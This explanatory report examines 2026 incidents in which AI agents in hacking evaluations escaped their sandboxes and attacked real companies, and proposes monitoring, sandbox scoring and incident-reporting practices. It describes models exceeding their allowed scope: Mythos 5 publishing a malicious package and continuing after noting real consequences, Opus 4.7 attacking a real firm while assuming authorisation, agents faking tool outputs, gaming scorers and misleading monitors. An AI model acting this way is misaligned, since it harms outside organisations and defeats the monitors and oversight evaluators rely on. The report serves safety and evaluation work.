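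#### Fictional names

Irregular's plan to recheck fictional names before each run should catch newly registered domains, but websites with merely similar names are also a risk. In one case, a model ended up on a website with a somewhat similar name and found credentials that someone had posted publicly.

Unregistered names can also cause trouble, like the package name that Mythos 5 used for its malware. An evaluator could register such names first or use domain endings reserved for testing, such as ".test", but the reserved endings would make the exercise look artificial. In a properly closed sandbox, none of these names can connect to an outside system, so checking them mainly protects outsiders when the network controls have failed.

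#### The prompt and the task

Someone also has to compare the prompt with the running environment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* observes that a test's scope can be correct while the environment is wrong. Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting each exercise and agreeing on the set-up with its customers. On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers and how it assesses their requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and how partners notify OpenAI of incidents.

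Anthropic asks partners to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which becomes false if someone misconfigures the network. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend stating the scope and any restrictions. Clear limits won't stop every model, since reminders of scope lost much of their effect on Mythos 5 within a few turns, but they mean a violation can't be blamed on an unclear prompt.

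Anthropic and AISI now check that a task has a solution within its scope. The simplest way is to run a known solution in the environment the agent will use. In long evaluations, evaluators have to repeat the check because a target can disappear during the run, as it did for Anthropic's internal research model.

Some tasks, like the unsolved ones in ExploitGym, can't pass such a check because nobody knows whether a solution exists. Evaluators could leave these tasks out, but they would lose some of the hardest ones, which are useful for measuring a stronger model. If they keep these tasks, the agent needs a way to report that it has failed.

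### During the run

For its internal cyber evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe the environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a flagged action before the harness carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners must run a comparable monitor whose instructions state the scope of the exercise. AISI promised live monitoring in August, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that it was in place.

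Anthropic tested its monitors on the summer's incidents and found that its new live monitors caught them reliably. The classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and those in Claude Code, its programming product, would have blocked two. The results are encouraging, but Anthropic knew what the attacks looked like when it ran the tests.

A live monitor that can end a run has to avoid false alarms. If it wrongly flags one action in 1,000, about 39% of harmless 500-action runs would end early. Such mistakes are likely in a hacking exercise because permitted attacks resemble forbidden ones, and Irregular says that existing tools flag most of the permitted attacks. Evaluators could have the monitor pause a doubtful run for a person to check, and end a run automatically only on unambiguous evidence, such as a successful connection from a closed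 sandbox to an outside address.

Evaluators must also decide how much of the model's reasoning the monitor should read. Anthropic's partners are to monitor the model's thinking along with its actions and network traffic. But Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's offline monitors, so evaluators could add a second monitor that sees only the model's actions and their results.

Anthropic put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments. During training, a model penalised for triggering the classifier might learn to evade detection instead of avoiding the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid encouraging this, but doesn't explain how.

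Somebody also has to decide in advance what should stop a run, as OpenAI's June alert showed. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend writing a policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, enforcing it automatically and practising it in drills. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity. They also suggest canaries, which are decoys placed where an agent should never go. For example, any attempt to use a fake administrator password shows that the agent has gone beyond its permitted access.

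The agent also needs a way to stop. Anthropic's rules for partners don't require one, but the September replays in which its internal research model could quit without penalty are a good reason to provide one. Evaluators should test the exit before the run, as they would test the target, because when Opus 4.6 tried to abort, the command didn't work.

An easy exit could lower measured capability if a model gives up on tasks it could have solved. Evaluators can reduce this effect by asking the agent to name the fault it found, then checking the report. If the environment was working, they can run the task again and record how often the model quit.

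### After the run

Reviewing transcripts is still a useful backstop, especially for faults that agents use often. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. In the evaluations that used its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking the sandbox's boundary to reach outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

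Evaluators can scan large collections of transcripts in stages, as Anthropic did in its September search. The first stage is the weak point, because nobody will read the transcripts it passes over. A firewall log is more direct evidence of internet access than addresses in a transcript, because it records the connection even if the agent never mentions it.

Network logs also provide a check that doesn't depend on the model's account of events. The Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic about evidence other than transcripts, to guard against a model that reasons its way past a correct conclusion. Traffic to the Tor network revealed AISI's incident. Evaluators should keep these logs where the agent can't change them, because OpenAI's agents faked some of the tool outputs in their own transcripts.

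The Vanguard USA reports that operators should confirm that the monitors, logging, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October, after completing what it calls a first phase of security work with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

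### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

A developer that hires an outside evaluator may not be able to test the evaluator's sandbox by attacking it, so a common way of describing a sandbox's strength would be useful. One attempt is the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which appeared in March 2026 and was still under community review when the chief executive of Coder described it in TechRadar. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores each layer for strength, from 0 to 4, and for granularity, from 0 to 3.

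The strength score depends on what enforces the limit:

- 0 means that nothing does.
- 1 means that the limit depends on the agent's cooperation, like a setting that a program is free to ignore.
- 2 means that software enforces it and the agent can't bypass it from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- 3 means that the kernel enforces it and nobody can reverse it once it is in place.
- 4 means that the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox at all, as in a machine with no network device.

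The seven strength scores, listed in order, form the product's "fingerprint". Coder's chief executive tried to work out the fingerprint of OpenAI's sandbox from public disclosures, but mostly could not.

| Layer | What it covers | His estimate for OpenAI's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host | No score, because OpenAI named no mechanism |
| Resource limits | Whether the agent can exhaust memory, disk or time | Not disclosed |
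| Filesystem boundary | What it can read, write or delete | Not disclosed |
| Network boundary | What it can communicate with | 2 |
| Credentials | Whether it can see, use or take them | 0 or 1 |
| Action governance | Whether it can do destructive or unauthorised things | 0 or 1, by design |
| Observability and audit | Whether people can see what it did | Partial |

The exercise shows how little outsiders could tell about the sandbox, but its estimates are questionable. The low credentials score is based on the stolen credentials that agents used to move through Hugging Face's systems. Those credentials didn't come from OpenAI's sandbox, so they reveal little about what the sandbox exposed.

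A weakness of the taxonomy is that it scores the kind of barrier without accounting for flaws in the software behind it. To count a threat as addressed, the taxonomy requires a minimum score in the relevant layers. For data theft, the filesystem, network and credentials layers must each score at least 2. OpenAI's network boundary would have met that minimum, yet agents got through it.

The score also doesn't show whether somebody set up the barrier correctly. A sandbox documented as having no network device would earn a 4 even if an engineer had connected it to a network by mistake. The project has scored 26 products, but Coder's chief executive writes that it inferred nearly every score from documentation. The project also supplies a probe that users can run against a real sandbox, and a score confirmed that way would be much more useful.

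No product does well on all seven layers, so the taxonomy suggests combining products and taking the highest score in each layer. This is reasonable if the products don't interfere with each other. But each added service gives an agent more software to attack, and a component meant to limit access can become the way out, as OpenAI's package server did.

Coder's chief executive himself sees two gaps, both of which match what went wrong in July. No layer covers the response after containment fails, such as shutting down automatically or replacing stolen credentials, and the observability score doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. He proposes automatic kill switches first, then safety officers at each developer who can stop a system, and outside auditors to check both.

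### What a test loses without the internet

Removing internet access is the surest way to protect outsiders, but it may make a model look less dangerous than it is. A model in a closed sandbox can't look up documentation, find a published exploit or rent a server, as a real attacker could. Irregular argues that some threat scenarios are less realistic without controlled internet access, which defeats the purpose of finding the risk before release. AISI gave its agents open access partly for the same reason.

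This argument has little bearing on Irregular's own incidents, because OpenAI says the tests were meant to be isolated, so closing the connection would not have removed any intended realism. AISI's case is a better example of the trade-off. AISI said its agents needed to download tools, but evaluators could meet most of that need by loading the tools in advance or allowing downloads from only a few sources.

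Open internet access can also make a measurement worse, since agents may find published answers or accounts that earlier agents left behind. The score then depends partly on what was online at the time of the test.

AISI points out that removing as much detail as possible from a closed environment can lead a model to detect that it is being tested, because the environment looks empty. The model might then behave better than usual or hide some of its ability. Filling the sandbox with realistic copies of websites would help, but copies take work to build and a strong model may still recognise them.

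AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It says it has tightened its controls, while aiming to keep the realism that its cyber ranges need. Its older sandboxing toolkit already supported case-by-case decisions by technical leads and the senior people responsible for the risk. AISI has also helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research, another AI testing organisation, adopt the toolkit's open-source software.

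Anthropic's default is no access. If an outside evaluator wants an exception for a pre-release model, the evaluator and Anthropic work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. That seems a better condition than having a good reason for access, because a good reason doesn't make access any safer.

Evaluators could also measure how much realism they lose by running tasks offline. They might run all the tasks offline, then repeat a small subset with filtered internet access and a person watching. If the scores are close, internet access adds little. A few dozen supervised runs would reveal only a large difference, but that is the kind that could change a release decision.

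### Shared guidance up to December 2026

The American document is the most developed of the government efforts. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. The document refers to AI as "super intelligence," the Trump administration's term (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

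NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one. The Vanguard USA says the agencies ask for voluntary reports of both. An open connection that no agent has yet used would plausibly count as a near-miss, so operators could log and share the fault before it harms anyone. Such reports could have helped in the spring, when several developers were using Irregular's environments and each could see only its own runs.

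The document also gives senior managers a part in the decision to run a test. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, organisations should assess the risks before starting a training run or evaluation, and go ahead only when their leadership is satisfied. That would make it harder to leave a decision like OpenAI's in June to the on-call staff.

Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does ask operators to open a channel for reports from affected outsiders, and it includes coordination with affected parties among its ten practices. But a victim has to know which operator to contact, and Hugging Face at first didn't know whose model had attacked it.

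NIST plans to update its core guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and to examine what AI systems should log, according to MeriTalk. On 12 October, the UK's AISI announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would work with industry on practices that could later inform formal standards, and said it wasn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. By December, the Australian government's cyber security website carried a publication called *Securing AI testing environments*.

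In August 2026, OpenAI said it would bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to improve how they run high-risk tests. Irregular promised an open white paper on best practice, including standards for internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part. As of December 2026, the white paper does not appear to have come out.

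## How reports separate environment faults from model behaviour

NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to report incidents, but outsiders can learn from a report only if it lets them judge the test and the model separately. They need to know the intended configuration, the configuration that actually ran, and the prompt. They also need to know how many runs the investigators searched and how they searched them, what the model did after signs appeared that its target was real, and how sure the investigators are of their findings.

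| | Anthropic, 30 July | Anthropic, 9 September | AISI, August | Irregular, 14 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | None | None | Open | Unclear |
| Actual internet access | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Prompt | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, plus one full transcript | Published | Paraphrased |
| Material searched | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts | 122 runs | No number |
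| How the events came to light | Transcript review, method not described | Fourth incident found while staff collected transcripts for METR; later two-stage scan, described in the report, found nothing else as severe | Network alert, with times | Work with a customer |
| Conduct after signs of reality | Described for each model | Tested with replays | Described, with quotations from the model | Not described |
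| Stated confidence | Cautious about comparing models, firm about their beliefs | Limits given for each method | Unsure what the agent believed | None |

The main strength of AISI's first report is its speed. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* notes that AISI published 35 pages within a week of discovering the problem, and compares this favourably with OpenAI's first disclosure about Hugging Face. OpenAI labelled that disclosure preliminary, according to Mondaq's *Houdini, Meet AI Agents*. OpenAI's August technical report is much stronger on the configuration, because it traces two months of misuse of the package server. It is weaker on motive, because it still describes agents looking for solutions, although Wijk and colleagues found that most were looking for the scorer.

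Irregular's post was misread because it left the intended configuration unclear. Irregular writes in one passage that internet access was "unintentionally made available" and in another that it "was enabled", and adds that controlled access is sometimes critical for realism. TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* read this as meaning that the models had "permitted internet access", which Irregular had switched on to measure their offensive skills. Irregular's chief executive later blamed a set-up error, but Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* notes that he had disclosed few technical details by November, despite an 11,000-word post in August. Irregular would have prevented the misreading by stating the intended and actual settings, which would have taken two lines.

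### Beliefs inferred from stated reasoning

Anthropic wrote in its July report that Claude "believed" the systems it attacked were part of the exercise. The transcripts showed only that Claude wrote this, and Anthropic withdrew the claim about belief in September. OpenAI made the same inference about its own model in the Irregular case, in a passage Willison quotes.

A long transcript can support several readings, so quoting the model doesn't solve the problem. In AISI's most serious run, Mythos 5 at first ruled out one method because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". Obsolete reports that it then went back and forth on whether it was in a simulation, and eventually wrote that this was happening on real GitHub, "so the consequences are genuine", while continuing the attack. Depending on whether a report quoted only the first remark or only the last, the model would look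 careful or seem to have known from the start that the consequences were real.

Investigators may also be reading another model's summary of the reasoning. At one point in the same run, the summarising model appears to have refused to rewrite Mythos 5's reasoning and left a refusal in its place. Reports should therefore state whether they quote raw reasoning or a summary.

Anthropic's September assessment handles this better by rating each transcript on several questions, from red (more concerning) to green. Mythos 5 got red both for ignoring strong evidence that its environment was real and for treating that evidence as irrelevant to its actions. Opus 4.7 got green for accepting that its target was real, but yellow for too little concern about the effects and for not checking whether it had permission. Anthropic calls the ratings subjective and says its researchers sometimes disagreed about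 what the evidence meant. Even so, a reader can reject one rating and accept the others, which isn't possible with a single verdict on what a model believed.

### What counts as one incident

Martin (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that Irregular had called the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The company declined to say whether other clients were affected. In the post that Blaze Media dates to 14 August, Irregular wrote that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents", since the issue came from a single evaluation scenario.

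Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, because each company that a model broke into has its own passwords to change and its own damage to assess. He also saw a contradiction with a later passage, in which Irregular links internet access to many incidents at several organisations. That objection is weaker, since the passage could refer to the incidents at AISI and elsewhere that did not involve Irregular.

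Irregular's statement has other problems. Anthropic had already written that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, so they can't all have come from one scenario, though they may have shared a network setting. Irregular also wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", yet Google confirmed its three break-ins more than a month later. Irregular may not have considered Google's case relevant, but it doesn't explain why.

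The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, also groups the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases together. That may suit a database built from news stories, but anyone who counts entries to see whether such incidents are becoming more common will undercount them.

Anthropic's own cases show how much depends on the unit:

| Unit | Anthropic's count | What the count is useful for |
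|---|---|---|
| Evaluation partner whose environments were open | 1 | Deciding where to look for the fault |
| Incident | 4 | Seeing how many different situations led to an attack |
| Run | 7 | Estimating how often it happens |
| Machine that installed the malicious package | 15 | Assessing the harm |

All these counts are correct, but rates based on different counts can't be compared. Suppose seven runs out of 40,000 end in an attack, and an evaluator groups them into three incidents. The rate is then 1 in 5,714 by runs and 1 in 13,333 by incidents. Irregular says that incidents occurred in "fewer than 1 in 10,000" of its simulations. Here, that claim would be true if the evaluator counted incidents but false if it counted runs.

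Woodward found a similar ambiguity in how Irregular explained the match between its fictional company and a real domain. Irregular blames human oversight, says the domain was not widely known, and warns that people keep registering new domains. Woodward argues that only one of these can be the actual cause, but the first two are compatible, because a reviewer can easily overlook an obscure website. The third applies only if the domain was registered after Irregular chose the name, which the registration date would settle.

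### Counts that leave out what the search could miss

Anthropic's July report describes a search of 141,006 runs, but that number doesn't show how reliably the search caught incidents, and the search missed one. If the report had said that an AI agent did the searching, readers would have known to treat its count of three incidents as a minimum.

The September scan found all four known incidents again, which is a partial check on its ability to detect incidents. A search that catches a share r of all incidents would find all four with probability r⁴. A search that catches only 47% would therefore find all four about 5% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against a search that misses half. The known incidents may also have been easier to find, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

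Investigators could get a better estimate by planting altered transcripts that contain different kinds of attack, including some in which the model insists that nothing is real. If the search finds all of 60 planted cases, it probably catches at least 95% of similar incidents. Reading a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside would help much less. Even if a sample of 3,000 contained no incidents, the rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 472,000 missed transcripts.

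Anthropic also doesn't say how many milder cases the scan found, only that there were no others "of similar or worse severity". A model that scans a stranger's server and gives up has done little harm, but counting such cases would show how often models try to reach systems outside the test environment.

### Two reporting frameworks

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects it to its tools. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information in a particular use. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act. Ezell and colleagues define these errors by the agent's observable outputs and behaviour, so the term doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

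The malicious package that Mythos 5 published is a good test of the framework. The system factors could include the alignment tasks that Anthropic left out of training. The contextual factors would include the false prompt, the open connection and the document that named an unregistered package. The cognitive error would look like a failure of understanding, since the model mistook evidence of the real internet for evidence of a simulation.

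That last entry would probably lead to the wrong remedy. Anthropic's replays suggest that the model hadn't simply misunderstood, since better evidence did little to change its actions. Ezell and colleagues warn that stated reasoning can be unfaithful, and they want developers to keep the exact model version, settings and complete logs so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. But their framework doesn't require investigators to test the classification this way, so an honest mistake and biased reasoning can end up under the same heading.

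The framework also has no clear category for the people who run the test. Its contextual factors cover only the task, tools and information, so it would be hard to record OpenAI's decision in June to let a run continue after an alert. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has levels for supervision and the organisation, which would be worth restoring.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a checklist for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations. They developed it with 23 experts for chemical and biological benchmarks, and think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Among other things, a report should give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the methods used to draw out the model's best performance, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result.

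OpenAI could have satisfied most of this checklist for its July run of ExploitGym by naming the two models, describing the reduced safeguards, giving the 898 tasks and explaining how it scored them. The checklist would not have required it to disclose that the agents shared a package server with a route to the internet, or that they could pass discoveries to each other. Sharing discoveries matters for the score as well as for safety, because a standard error calculated as if the runs were independent would probably be too small.

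The closest item covers results under alternative testing conditions. It might have prompted OpenAI to compare its test harness with its production harness before the attack, instead of only afterwards. Three more items would cover most of what went wrong this summer: the intended network access and the result of testing it, any services shared between runs, and the number of runs that used a leak, with the rule for scoring them.

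Evaluators may object that publishing the details of a sandbox helps an agent or an attacker get out of it. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave hazardous biological details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, whose statement then appears in the report. The same approach would work for sandbox details.

### Who judges, and on what terms

The developer usually has the best evidence about its model and the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. Several outside reviews have tried to correct for this, on very different terms:

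| Review in 2026 | What the reviewers could see | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, in METR's own tests | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Wijk and colleagues on the Hugging Face attack, August | About 1,300 transcripts, during six days at OpenAI | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's risk report, October | The risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review |
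| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October | Internal tools and systems | Limited redactions, no prior approval |
| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, November | Internal data and interviews with staff | Anthropic redacted a lot |

A veto is harder to correct for than a redaction, because readers can see that a passage is missing but usually won't know that a blocked review exists. If a developer vetoed every critical review, all the published ones would be reassuring, whatever the reviewers had found. METR at least disclosed Anthropic's veto. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, METR's October review questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, so the veto did not block all criticism.

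Redactions can still remove the information a reader most needs. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions in the November study removed some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Neither reason would justify hiding how a model behaved in a faulty sandbox, so an incident review should need fewer redactions.

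METR's embedded team has the best terms so far. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR can publish its assessments of incidents without approval, but things such as customer data and details of model architecture can be redacted.

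To attribute a failure to the environment or the model, reviewers need to rerun the model with different evidence as well as read documents. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with OpenAI's research model. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing "sampling access" to the relevant models with METR, which would let METR repeat the replays with its own edits and graders. Anthropic's September description of the agreement mentions transcripts and employees but not sampling.

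Reviewers should also say how sure they are. For a 2025 risk report, Anthropic gave METR and an internal team unpublished evidence, and both wrote reviews that stated their confidence in the report's conclusions. Both agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. Reviewers of an incident could state their confidence separately for conclusions about the environment and conclusions about the model.

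### Records that survive the test

A customer may learn months after a run that the evaluator's environment was faulty. A commentary in SC Media proposes that every run leave a dated record of the harness version, the network policy, the targets, the model and its safeguards, whether the run shared infrastructure with other customers, and where the evidence is stored. If the evaluator later finds a fault, it can look up which runs used the affected set-up.

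The proposal adds two contractual rights for customers. The evaluator would have to tell customers about any serious fault in infrastructure their runs had used, even if it found the fault during someone else's test. Customers could also ask the evaluator to check their past runs against the faulty configuration. These rights would help smaller customers most, because large developers can often get such answers through their working relationships.

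This would have been useful in July, when Irregular had to work out which developers its open environments had affected. But a record copied from the intended settings would have listed all those runs as isolated, so the record needs a measurement, such as the result of a connection test at the start and end of the run. The record also can't reveal a fault nobody has discovered, or show what the model did with the access.

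### What the law requires

No law in force by December 2026 appears to require developers to report environment faults and model behaviour separately. According to Ezell and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A draft of the accompanying code of practice asked signatories for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. As of 2025, the EU had not explained how to carry out that analysis or what information it should use.

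California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Most of the law's definition of such incidents concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it would mostly exclude break-ins like those of the summer. The US federal guidance of October 2026 is voluntary.

Reporting duties that apply only to serious harm don't cover the faults that are easiest to fix. The OECD definitions that Ezell and colleagues use also include hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident and are much like the near-misses in the American guidance.

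It is also unclear whether anyone filed a report under existing rules. The Record found in August that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators.

### A specimen entry

Some accounts treat the environment and the model as competing explanations. According to thezvi, Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from this. The Next Web likewise described a problem in the evaluation supply chain "rather than four independent model failures". Anthropic's statement of 31 August, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, is better because it lists both an operational failure and two alignment issues.

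The entry below does the same for the Opus 4.7 incident, using what Anthropic, Irregular and OpenAI have disclosed. The confidence levels, owners and closing conditions are suggestions.

| | Environment finding | Model finding |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The prompt said there was no internet access, but the connection was open. The fictional target shared its name with a real website. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. | Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In all four, it recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, and continued. |
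| Evidence | Anthropic and Irregular both confirm the open connection. OpenAI reports a similar name match in its own test with Irregular. | The transcripts record the attacks. In replays, the model engaged the real system 69% of the time with no added clue and never after the operator prohibited it. |
| Evidence on the other side | Irregular says the instructions gave the target's internal addresses, so the model had some guidance on where to look. | When questioned, the model said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. |
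| Confidence | High that the connection was open. Low on why, because the accounts differ. | High on the actions. Moderate that the model assumed permission without checking, because the replays began partway through and AI graders scored them. |
| Not known | How many runs had the open connection | How often the model failed to reach its target and stayed inside the test |
| Owner | Irregular for the repair, Anthropic for checking it | Anthropic |
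| Can close when | An independent tester finds no route out of a fresh copy | The model checks its authorisation in a closed replica with the original faults restored |

The missing number in the model column matters most, because without it nobody can tell how often Opus 4.7 attacks outsiders when it can't reach its target. Anthropic and Irregular could probably find the number in their logs, but the entry should leave the rate blank until they publish it.
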